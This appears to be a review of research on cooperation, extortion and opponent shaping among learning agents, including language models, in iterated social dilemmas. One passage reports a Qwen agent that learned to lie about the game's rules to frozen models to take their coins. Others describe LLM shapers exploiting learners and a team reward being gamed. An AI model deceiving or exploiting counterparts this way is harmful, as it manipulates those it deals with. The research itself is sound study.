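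Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG only in games between two players, even when the training pool was larger. With more players in a game, a learner's update would depend on all of their actions, and each agent's influence on it would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

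## Ordinary training against diverse co-players: the 2026 sequence-model experiments

Weis and colleagues trained all their learning agents as recurrent networks that maximise their own reward, without assigning any to be naive learners or shapers. The training was unusual only in its choice of co-players. The researchers expected that adapting to varied co-players in context would be a "functional drop-in replacement" for a naive learner's weight updates.

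### The training pool

The agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0 for 100 rounds. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a tabular agent with a fixed memory-one strategy. Each tabular agent has its own five cooperation probabilities, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A learning agent is not told which kind of co-player it is facing and has to work that out from the game so far.

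Few of the tabular agents reward cooperation. Suppose a tabular agent settles at a cooperation rate of x against a player who always cooperates, and y against one who always defects. Always cooperating earns 2x − 1 points per round and always defecting earns 2y, so cooperating is better only if x exceeds y by more than ½. This holds for about 7% of tabular agents when their probabilities are uniformly random. Against some others, the best response is to cooperate only after certain outcomes. An agent that ignored its co-player's behaviour would do best to defect in every round, earning an average of 1 point. If the learning agents cooperate with each other, they are therefore unlikely to have learned a general habit of cooperating from the tabular agents.

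### A2C, the standard method

Weis and colleagues ran the experiments with two training methods. Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, is a common policy-gradient method. The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent design, with a running memory of 128 numbers. After each round it gives a probability for each move and an estimate V of the discounted reward still to come. In its simplest form, the method scores a move by its advantage:

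A = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the round and γ is 0.99. A positive advantage means that the round went better than the network predicted, so the update makes that move more likely. Weis and colleagues used an extended version that also gives a move direct credit for rewards in later rounds, and added a small bonus for unpredictable play so that the agents kept exploring.

Each agent updates its weights as if the co-player were part of the environment, so an A2C agent's weight updates are those of a naive learner.

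### Predictive Policy Improvement

The other method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is new. It trains a GRU of the same size to predict the rest of the game: the outcome of each round, the agent's reward and the agent's own next move. The agent uses this model to simulate the future and to provide a starting point for its policy.

Before each move, the agent considers cooperating and defecting in turn. It lets the model continue the game for 15 rounds after each, repeats this several times and averages the total rewards to get an estimate Q. It then chooses move a after history h with probability

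π(a | h) = p(a | h) · exp(β · Q(h, a)) / Z(h)

where p(a | h) is the probability the model gives to the agent making that move, and Z(h) scales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β determines how strongly the estimates count. Weis and colleagues set it to 0.01, which makes each adjustment small. If the model gives both moves a probability of 50% and cooperating comes out 10 points ahead over the 15 rounds, the agent cooperates with a probability of 52.5%.

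These small improvements add up over 30 phases. In each phase, a network with fresh random weights learns to predict all the games collected so far, and the agent then plays 20,000 more games with the reweighted policy. The next network learns from these games too, so its predictions of the agent's own moves already include some of the improvement, and the reweighting adds more.

The first network needs games to learn from before any agent has played, so Weis and colleagues pretrain it on 200,000 games between random tabular agents. These games stay in the training data and still make up about a quarter of it in the last phase.

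The reweighting formula comes from maximizing reward minus a penalty, weighted by 1/β, for moving away from the model's predictions. The full problem is hard to solve because changing the policy also changes the distribution of histories. The formula is the exact solution if that distribution is held fixed. Weis and colleagues prove that this simplified problem has the same value and gradient as the full one at the model's own policy. A small β keeps the new policy close to the model's own, where the approximation is good.

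PPI is a variant of Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation, which usually trains a separate network to estimate Q. The idea of having an agent predict its own moves comes from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). That paper presents a theory of agents that model themselves as part of the world they predict, and describes the equilibria such agents can reach.

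### One network on two timescales

In the earlier experiments, a slow-learning agent shaped a fast-learning one. Here each network plays both roles. During a game its weights are fixed, but its behaviour adapts to the co-player, so the co-player can shape it. Between games, training updates its weights to increase its reward, including reward it earned by influencing how the co-player adapted.

Suppose agents A and B are playing each other, and A loses 1 point by cooperating in round 10 instead of defecting. B sees this and becomes 2 percentage points more likely to cooperate in each of the next 50 rounds. A gains 0.04 points per round from this, or 1.56 in total after discounting, so an A2C update would make A more likely to cooperate at that point. With only ten rounds left, A would gain just 0.38 points from the same move, so shaping B's behaviour is worthwhile early in the game but not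 at the end. PPI's lookahead is only 15 rounds, so it would make A more likely to cooperate only if B's probability of cooperating rose by more than about 3½ percentage points in each of those rounds.

A2C accounts for this influence without a special term, because B reacts within the same game and B's reaction affects the rewards A2C already counts. Batch averaging, which COALA-PG was designed to handle, is also no longer a problem, because an in-context learner responds only to the game it is playing.

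In-context learning is a limited substitute for naive learning. A naive learner's update moves it towards higher reward against almost any co-player, but an in-context learner has only the responses it acquired in training, which could be poor against co-players unlike those it encountered there. Experiments therefore have to test whether it moves towards a best response.

### Testing the chain step by step

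Weis and colleagues split the proposed mechanism into steps and trained agents for each step separately before combining the steps in the mixed pool. They then removed parts of the pool to test whether cooperation depended on them.

| Experiment | Who learns | Co-players | Result with PPI | Result with A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A new agent | Tabular agents | Best response within the game | Same |
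| Step 2 | A new agent | The agent from step 1, frozen | Extortion, about 0.9 per round | Exploitation, about 1.25 per round |
| Step 3 | Two agents from step 2 | Each other | Cooperation | Cooperation at first, then defection in some runs |
| Mixed pool | New agents | Half learners, half tabular agents | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Identity revealed | New agents | Same as mixed pool | Defection | Defection |
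| No tabular agents | New agents | Another learner | Defection | Defection |

### From diversity to extortion

In step 1, the agents trained only against tabular agents. Weis and colleagues then tested the trained agents against fixed strategies, and within a single game the agents settled on the best response to each. This is to be expected, since the training rewards an agent for working out which tabular agent it is facing.

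It also suggests why such an agent would yield to extortion. Press and Dyson's extortioners are memory-one strategies, like the tabular agents, although a randomly drawn tabular agent is seldom close to an extortioner. The best response to an extortioner is to cooperate fully, so an agent that can find the best response to any memory-one strategy will let itself be extorted.

Step 2 tested this by freezing the weights of the agent from step 1 and training a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game, and the new agent learned to exploit that adaptation to get the larger share. The PPI exploiter earned about 0.9 points per round, less than the 1 point from mutual cooperation, so its co-player did not cooperate fully throughout the game. The A2C exploiter earned about 1.25, close to the 1.29 that an extortioner with a factor of 3 gets from a co-player that always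 cooperates.

The A2C exploiter's higher score is not necessarily better evidence of extortion. Weis and colleagues point out that its results during the game followed an irregular pattern, which suggests a complex adversarial strategy, while the PPI exploiter's results looked more like ordinary extortion. An adversarial strategy might depend on a quirk of one network and have little to do with best responses. Weis and colleagues also can't tell whether the A2C exploiter was better or its victim was weaker. Training each exploiter against the other method's frozen agent would help answer that.

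A simpler check would be to have the frozen agents play a textbook extortioner, which cooperates with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0 after the four outcomes. This strategy doesn't learn, so it can't exploit an agent's quirks. If a frozen agent came to cooperate with it almost all the time, the agent would be responding to the incentives.

It would also be useful to test whether the trained exploiters in step 2 rely on changing their behaviour during the game. One could fit a fixed memory-one strategy to their average behaviour and see whether it does as well as they do. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* includes a similar control. Its agent changes its policy after every match, and a naive learner playing against it ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds. When the agent instead played its final policy in every match, the learner cooperated in only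 14.1%. The learner's high cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed over time.

### Two extortioners meet

In step 3, two PPI agents began with the extortion policies from step 2 and trained against each other. They became more cooperative during each game, as each one's demands changed how the other adapted, whereas two fixed extortioners would have kept defecting against each other. The weight updates then reinforced the shift towards cooperation, which grew over many games. Exact-gradient agents had also gone from mutual extortion to cooperation, but only through parameter changes between games, because memory-one players can't adapt within a game.

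The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some of the five pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

Another possible reason is what the agents had learned before they met. An A2C exploiter starts with random weights and trains against one frozen co-player. It never needs to tell different co-players apart, so it may have little ability to adapt to a new one. A PPI exploiter keeps the 200,000 games between tabular agents in its training data, even when it is playing only one co-player. PPI agents therefore still learned from varied behaviour in steps 2 and 3, unlike A2C agents.

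PPI was more stable than A2C, as expected if variety sustains in-context adaptation, but the methods also differ in many other ways. In addition, the A2C settings changed between steps 2 and 3. A move's direct credit for later rewards halved about every 69 rounds in step 2 but about every 11 rounds in step 3, so step 3 depended more on the network's own estimates of those rewards. Adding some games against tabular agents to A2C's third step, or removing the pretraining games from PPI's, could help show whether variety explains the difference in stability.

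### The mixed pool

When agents trained in the mixed pool from the start, they learned to cooperate with each other under both methods, across ten random seeds. They have to keep adapting in their games against tabular agents, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. That would explain why A2C was more reliable here than in step 3, where nothing required the agents to stay adaptable. But the bonus for unpredictable play was also ten times as large in the mixed pool, which may have helped.

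Weis and colleagues also looked at games from the middle of training, before the agents had settled. Both PPI and A2C agents began a game by trying to extort their co-player, and cooperation between learners increased as the game went on. The learners mostly defected against tabular agents that didn't play anything like tit-for-tat. These games are the most direct sign that extortion occurs in the mixed pool itself, not just in the separate steps.

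The method is simpler than earlier ones, but A2C doesn't seem to need less play. The mid-training games for A2C came after 70,000 updates. If each update used 4,096 games, as the batch size suggests, the agents had played about 287 million games by then, or 29 billion rounds. That is more than 20 times as many rounds as a COALA-PG agent played in its mixed pool. PPI used far fewer real games, 600,000 over all 30 phases plus the pretraining, but it had to simulate many continuations before every move.

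### What happened when the agents knew their co-player

In the first ablation, Weis and colleagues gave the network information about its co-player at the start of each game. This was the co-player's full list of cooperation probabilities if it was a tabular agent, or a row of zeros if it was another learner. With this information, the learners defected against each other.

Weis and colleagues conclude that in-context inference is critical for cooperation. An agent that is given a tabular agent's strategy at the start doesn't have to infer it during the game, so training doesn't push it to become adaptable, and an agent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted.

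An agent could also tell from the row of zeros that it was facing another learner, so it could use one policy for learners and another for tabular agents. It would then train the first policy only in games between learners, and two naive learners that start out playing at random usually end up defecting. The ablation therefore removed both the need to infer a co-player's strategy and the uncertainty about whether the co-player was a learner. Either change could have caused the defection.

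Identity information can also reduce cooperation for a different reason. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained populations of 32 agents that chose their own partners for the prisoner's dilemma. When agents saw only a partner's last move, adding the partner's identity lowered mutual cooperation to less than 30%. When they saw the partner's last five or ten moves as well as its identity, mutual cooperation was above 50% and not significantly different from the level without identities. Son and colleagues explain that knowing identities helps defectors find partners who always cooperate and avoid those who retaliate. This doesn't require extortion, but agents must be able to choose their partners or at least treat them differently.

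### What happened without tabular agents

The second ablation removed the tabular agents from the pool, and the learners again defected. For PPI, it also replaced the pretraining games with games in which both players moved completely at random.

This second change could cause defection by itself. In games of random moves, neither player's choices affect what the other does next. A model trained on these games will predict that cooperating loses a point without making the other player more likely to cooperate, so the simulated continuations will favour defection from the first phase. PPI never discards old games, so they remain in the training data in later phases. The PPI agents may have defected because they had never encountered reciprocation, whether or not they could adapt.

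The A2C result avoids this problem because A2C has no pretraining. But without the tabular agents, the A2C agents were two naive learners playing each other from a random start, which other researchers had already found to end in defection. So the comparison shows that the tabular agents matter but not why, since they add variety, include some co-players that return cooperation, and make it uncertain which players are learners.

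### A possible reciprocator in the pool

Uncertainty about the co-player can support cooperation without extortion. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied games with a known last round, in which two players who are both known to be selfish defect throughout. They added a small probability δ that player Y can only play tit-for-tat, and player X doesn't know whether Y is restricted in this way.

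If a selfish Y ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players then know that it is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. Early in a long game, Y would lose much more from this than it could gain from one defection. A selfish Y therefore imitates tit-for-tat until few rounds remain, and X does well to cooperate with it. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game.

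Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) varied whether players could build a reputation and what they believed about their opponents. The players' responses strongly supported the theory, though they also seemed to have some natural willingness to cooperate.

This theory fits the main results of Weis and colleagues surprisingly well. In the mixed pool, a learner can't rule out that its co-player is a reciprocating tabular agent, and the learners cooperate. They defect when this doubt is removed, either by revealing the co-players' identities or by taking the tabular agents out of the pool.

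The proof matches these experiments less well quantitatively. For the payoffs used here, it guarantees that a selfish Y imitates tit-for-tat while more than 8/δ + 2 rounds remain. For this guarantee to apply at the start of a 100-round game, δ must be above 8%, but only one tabular agent in 10,000 has all four response probabilities within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's. However, Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are loose and that other kinds of uncertainty may work too. Tabular agents that reciprocate less exactly are also more common.

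Their theory also doesn't predict the attempts at extortion that Weis and colleagues saw in the middle of training, because it describes how perfectly rational players behave in equilibrium, not how learners get there. Both explanations could be partly right. Extortion might lead the learners to cooperate, and uncertainty about the co-player might then help keep them cooperating.

### Population effects and similar agents

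Another possibility is that the mix of strategies alone leads learners to reciprocate. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), each agent is selfish and short-sighted, and follows the gradient of its own payoff against the population as a whole. At first, all the agents stop forgiving defections. If some agents learn more slowly than others, slow learners that reciprocate strongly can still be reciprocating after this stage, and the population can then reach generous tit-for-tat instead of constant defection.

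Tabular agents have fixed policies, so the reciprocators among them never disappear from the pool. These reciprocators might draw the other agents towards reciprocity even if no agent adapted during a game. But few of the tabular agents reward steady cooperation, so together they could well push an agent with a short memory towards defection. Nobody seems to have tried training memory-one learners in this pool.

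PPI agents might also cooperate because they are similar to each other. Their training data combines games from all phases. If both learners mostly defected in the early phases and mostly cooperated in the later ones, an agent's cooperation is correlated with its co-player's across the data, even in rounds where neither influenced the other. The model may then predict that a cooperative move will be followed by more cooperation from the co-player than the move would cause. In their theory of self-prediction, Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself, even in a single round, if it treats its own choices as evidence of what the copy will do. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because A2C agents also cooperated in the mixed pool and they don't predict anyone's moves.

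### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several changes to the mixed pool would help to distinguish variety from these other causes. None of them needs new methods.

| Change | If the learners still cooperate | If they defect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the tabular agents with copies of one that always cooperates with probability ½ | Neither variety nor reciprocators are needed | At least one of them is needed |
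| Replace the tabular agents with copies of tit-for-tat | A possible reciprocator is enough | Reciprocators don't help without variety |
| Let the learners remember only the last round | In-context learning isn't needed | A longer memory matters |
| Reveal which co-players are learners, but not the tabular agents' probabilities | Adaptability is enough | Uncertainty about the kind of co-player matters |
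| Remove tabular agents from the pool, but keep their games in PPI's pretraining | Varied data is enough | Agents must keep meeting varied co-players |

The last of these is relevant to language models, which have read about many kinds of behaviour before they ever play a game.

Weis and colleagues also kept the share of games against tabular agents at one half throughout. If their explanation is right, cooperation should fail when that share is very low, because agents would lose the ability to adapt, and when it is very high, because how they treat other learners would hardly affect their reward. Varying the share would show how wide the range in between is, which matters because a developer can't choose who else will be in the population.

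All the experiments used the same game with the same payoffs. It isn't known whether agents that adapt during the game would learn to yield in Chicken, where LOLA agents kept crashing into each other.

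## Language-model experiments: defection, exploitation and reciprocity

Large language models already learn in context, and their training text describes almost every way people treat each other. Weis and colleagues therefore expect their results to apply to these models, and call mixed training a "scalable and computationally efficient path" to cooperative behaviour. But their experiments used small recurrent networks, not language models. Judging by the layer sizes, these networks had fewer than 100,000 weights, and they only handled moves and rewards in a single game.

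VentureBeat reported this differently, writing that the technique works by "training an LLM agent" and that the agent updates its "core foundation model weights" as it plays. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told the site that developers could reproduce the dynamics with standard algorithms, using co-players that differ in their system prompts, fine-tuning or policies. His claim is a prediction about language models, and experiments have so far tested only parts of it.

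### Cooperative habits and greedy training

Language models tend to cooperate before anyone trains them to play. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of recent models and prompts. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that training a model on its own reward can remove this tendency. They trained models with 4 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

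One game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Descriptions of the game were probably in the models' training data, so the prompt omitted its name and labelled the moves A and B.

In the game Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each agent values all items of the same kind at either 1 or 10 each, and both agents know all the values. They simultaneously propose how many of each kind to take. If they ask for more than is available, they split the items in proportion to their requests. Their combined earnings are highest when each item goes to the agent who values it more, but each agent earns more in a given round by asking for everything.

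Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Each agent gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1, so they have to talk to find out who should get the coins. Each sends one message in its own words, and then both make their proposals. The game reveals hands and proposals after every round, so an agent can detect a lie about a hand and retaliate.

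When both agents report their hands truthfully, the agent with the losing hand can leave all ten coins to the other agent, or ask for all ten and get five. Asking earns it 5 points and reduces the other agent's score by 50. In this case, Trust-and-Split is a donation game in which the benefit is ten times the cost, compared with twice the cost in Weis and colleagues' game. Two agents that always leave the coins to the winning hand average 50 points per round, while two that always ask for everything average 27.5.

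Piche and colleagues used a multi-agent version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method commonly used to train language models. The agents play a group of games with the same random draws, such as the same hands, and the method scores each move by how much more the agent earned from that point on than it did in the other games of the group. The agents trained against their current selves, and training changed only a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter.

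All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rewards started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it, while Llama and Gemma went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents kept reporting their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

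This result is more informative because Trust-and-Split rewards cooperation generously. Leaving the coins gives up 5 points and a returned favour is worth 50, so leaving them raises a player's expected score if it makes the co-player more than about 10 percentage points likelier to return the favour. Evidently, either the models didn't reciprocate that much or the training signal was too noisy to reveal the benefit. In both cases, training can remove a habit of cooperating unless that habit depends on what the co-player does.

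### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then changed the training rule. LOLA would have been too expensive, since its cost grows with the square of the number of weights. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It replaces a move's ordinary advantage A with the credit

C(t) = A(t) + βγ · B(t) · [γA(t−1) + γ²A(t−2) + …]

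where B(t) is the co-player's advantage in the same round, γ is a discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The bracket adds up how well recent rounds went for the agent, with the latest counting most. If they went well, the rule gives extra credit to moves that help the co-player. If they went badly, it gives extra credit to moves that hurt it.

The derivation assumes that the co-player more often chooses actions that have higher long-run value to it. The agent's present move is one of the consequences of the co-player's earlier moves, so it affects how valuable those moves turn out to be. When those moves were good for the agent, the agent gains by making them rewarding for the co-player too.

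The payoffs 1, −1, 2 and 0 give a simple example. Count only the current round and compare each move with the average of the two. Cooperating then has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the co-player. Let the bracket contain only the effect of the co-player's last move, which is +1 if it cooperated and −1 if it defected, before discounting. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the added term is 0.81 in size:

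| Co-player's last move | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31 | 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31 |
| Defected | −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31 | 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31 |

The agent learns to play tit-for-tat, copying its co-player's last move. With β = 0.5, the added term shrinks to about 0.4, and defecting gets the higher credit in both rows. Piche and colleagues found that when β was too large, agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because the term is a product and is also positive when both factors are negative. They used the smallest β that reliably moved agents away from greedy play, which was 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the game.

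The rule needs the co-player's advantages, and therefore both agents' rewards, during training but not afterwards. For more than two players, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that sums the extra term over all co-players.

Piche and colleagues also kept a buffer of the agent's earlier versions and played half of the training games against them.

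### Results with cooperators and greedy agents

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way with eight random seeds per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average points per round in the other two games. The first number in each pair is the score of the agent named first.

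| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator, greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Agents in Trust-and-Split had to talk, so Piche and colleagues could not write the cooperators and greedy agents by hand. They trained the greedy agents with ordinary GRPO and the cooperators with GRPO on the sum of both agents' rewards. The cooperators did very well together, scoring 49.9 points each, but had no defence against a greedy partner.

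The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy agents, and a greedy agent earned far less against them than they earned with each other. The Advantage Alignment agents also took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators, which tit-for-tat wouldn't do, so they had learned some exploitation as well as reciprocity.

In each of these two games, two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. Without them, the Trust-and-Split average is about 46 points, close to the maximum of 50. In the failed runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own text while playing no longer matched those used in the updates, and its language degenerated until it stopped following the required format. When Piche and colleagues trained another model, Olmo3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three seeds broke down. The evidence that the method works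 with language models therefore comes from one model family, and some attempts to reproduce its success on small games have failed.

Asking for reciprocity in the prompt worked less well. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the two splitting games.

### Agents trained to exploit a fixed model

An agent that copes with greedy players might still have a weakness that a learner could find. Piche and colleagues tested for this by freezing a model and training a Qwen agent against it with ordinary GRPO.

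The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates in Trust-and-Split, the Qwen agent began to exploit it, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. One tactic was to misstate the rules. When the Qwen agent held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and used its reasoning for arithmetic. GPT-5 nano fell for the same kind of deception after about 150 updates, though this was a single run.

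Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner came to cooperate instead. This is what theory predicts for a co-player close to tit-for-tat.

The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B resembles the second step of Weis and colleagues, in which a new agent learned to extort a frozen one, but it doesn't confirm that step for language models. Extortion makes cooperating the co-player's best response, whereas GPT-OSS-120B gave up coins because of a false belief and would have earned more by checking the rules.

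### ShapeLLM: exploiting a model while it learns

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied a co-player that learns. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the meta-game of M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Both agents are copies of gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and reply with a single word such as "C" or "D". They play 20-round episodes in five parallel games. The naive learner reads the rules and the last round's moves, and updates its weights after every episode. The shaper also reads a running count of outcomes, and updates only after five episodes, to increase its total reward over all of them.

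The payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma were 3, 0, 4 and 1. In Chicken, a crash cost each player 5 points. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses a point if they differ. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together paid 4 each and hunting hare together paid 1 each. These are the average rewards per round after training, over five seeds for the shaper:

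| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Two naive learners in the stag hunt settled on hare in nine runs out of ten. The shaper got its co-player to hunt stag every time, and both gained, because the shaper's best outcome needed the co-player's help. The shaper also led the pair to cooperate in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave it 6 points for mutual cooperation. It had no reason to defect in that version, so the game wasn't a social dilemma for both players.

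### Why the co-player fell below mutual defection

The co-player's 0.10 is well below the 1 point it would have earned from mutual defection. No fixed strategy could hold a best-responding player that low, because always defecting earns at least 1 per round with these payoffs, whatever the other player does. This also limits how much the extortioner can earn. If the co-player always cooperates and gets exactly 1, the extortioner must be cooperating in one round out of three, and earns 3.67.

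To earn 3.96 while its co-player earned 0.10, the shaper must have defected against a cooperating co-player in more than 96% of rounds. The co-player could have earned at least ten times as much by defecting. It also earned less than it could have in matching pennies, where choosing at random would have guaranteed it an average of 0. The two outcomes in which the shaper won came up about equally often, so the shaper must have been predicting its co-player's moves.

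This shaper kept changing its play while its co-player learned, whereas the theory of extortion assumes that the extortioner stays the same. Both agents cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for long enough to keep the co-player cooperating, and slowly reduced it to almost nothing. The co-player had learned to cooperate while doing so still benefited it, and it didn't unlearn this when the benefit disappeared. In 2022, M-FOS had pushed a small naive learner below the mutual-defection payoff, also by changing its play during the learner's training.

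The co-player probably failed to recover because it had almost stopped defecting. Each update used 100 rounds of play, and a model that cooperates 99% of the time defects only about once in 100 rounds, which leaves very little defection to compare with cooperation. Training also penalised the co-player for moving away from the original model, which cooperated fairly often. In a further test, co-players that began by cooperating 75%, 50% and 25% of the time ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points. This ordering fits the explanation, although the differences are within the margins of error.

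If so, the 0.10 is temporary. A learner that kept training against the frozen shaper should eventually learn to defect, and both would then earn about 1. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the payoffs right after the joint training, when the shaper's advantage was greatest. Continuing the learner's training would be an easy way to test this.

ShapeLLM shows that one language model can exploit another's fine-tuning without access to its weights. However, the co-player adapts through weight updates, and within a game it sees only the last round, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether in-context learning can be exploited. Each shaper faced a naive learner, so it is not yet known whether two such shapers would push each other towards cooperation, as the small networks of Meulemans and colleagues did.

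### Near misses in 2026

Nobody seems to have trained language models on their own rewards against a mixed pool of co-players in a social dilemma. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) points out that mixed-motive games for language models already exist, but are used to test models, not to train them. It argues that adapting today's large multi-agent training systems to such games would take fewer resources than building something new.

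The closest work uses competitive games. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B against pools of fixed opponents. The model played three games in a row against the same unidentified opponent, and after each game it wrote itself a note about what had gone wrong. The reward was the improvement from each game to the next, which adds up to the score in the last game. In Tic-Tac-Toe against a search program, the model's success rate in the last game was 67%, compared with 22% after ordinary GRPO training and 24% for a method that used only written reflections. In Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, it reached the theoretical maximum of 65.6%, but prompting alone reached 64.8%. *From Player to Master* (2026) also trained language models against a varied pool, with written strategies for games such as rock-paper-scissors.

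*MAGE* supports the first step in the argument for language models, that training against varied opponents can improve their adaptation in context. However, its games offer no gains from cooperation, so they can't show how two such models would play a social dilemma against each other.

Bargaining is closer to a dilemma, since both sides gain from a deal but each wants the better price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned to extract more than twice the surplus that leading models did, even from stronger counterparties it had not encountered before. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained an agent on buyers with diverse budgets, and the agent learned to probe them and anchor prices. Both studies reward the agent for the surplus it captures. They show that training on varied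 partners can produce a skilled exploiter, which is only an intermediate step on the route to cooperation that Weis and colleagues describe.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) used Cleanup, a well-known social dilemma and the larger game behind CleanUp-lite, but gave all the agents a shared team reward, which removes the conflict between their interests. In a kitchen game from the same paper, the team's reward rose because one agent had learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle, so a high total reward isn't enough to show that agents cooperate.

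### Why learning in context hasn't been enough

Three explanations are plausible: language models may adapt too weakly within a game, they may have trained too briefly, or they may have trained with the wrong co-players.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that language models adapt only weakly to their partners and to risk. It tested five production models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends up short of its target of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. In some games, a model's five partners were scripts that either never contributed, which put the target out of reach, or always contributed 4, which guaranteed that it would be met. The best response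 to either is to contribute nothing, but no model did so. Two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled. Several models could correctly say which strategy earned more at a given risk, yet hardly changed their contributions.

The standard prompt didn't tell the models to maximise their own payoff, so unclear instructions may explain some of this. A prompt with that instruction reduced most models' contributions when there was no risk. But under that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar gap between understanding a co-player and acting on that understanding.

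Other studies found models that adapt quickly. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classic strategies. The models performed as well as the best of these strategies and responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy mid-game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models that always cooperated with each other switched to defection when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that defected.

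These findings are easier to reconcile if the models reciprocate out of habit. A reciprocator punishes defection and returns cooperation, and does well in a tournament. It differs from a best-responding player mainly in that it cooperates with partners who would cooperate regardless and resists extortioners. Weis and colleagues' argument depends on agents that yield to extortion because yielding increases their reward.

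*SODE* (2026) proposes testing models against the extortionate and generous strategies that Hilbe and colleagues had used with students. It measures how much more a model cooperates with the generous strategies, and treats continued cooperation with an exploitative partner as a failure. These partners suit the present question, but the scoring would have to be reversed, because an agent that maximises its own reward should learn to cooperate fully with both kinds of partner. A large difference in cooperation would mean that the agent resists extortion as people do.

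Short training seems a weaker explanation. Small networks did need a great deal of play. The A2C agents of Weis and colleagues had played nearly 300 million games while still early in training, whereas a whole Trust-and-Split run by Piche and colleagues had roughly 90,000. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, a method that trained only in self-play learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma after 256,000 lifetimes, each a series of matches, and M-FOS took about 2.8 million. But by the time their training stopped, the language models had moved away from cooperation and settled into greedy play. Once every game in a group ends in the same greedy result, GRPO has no differences left to learn from, so more of the same training would change nothing.

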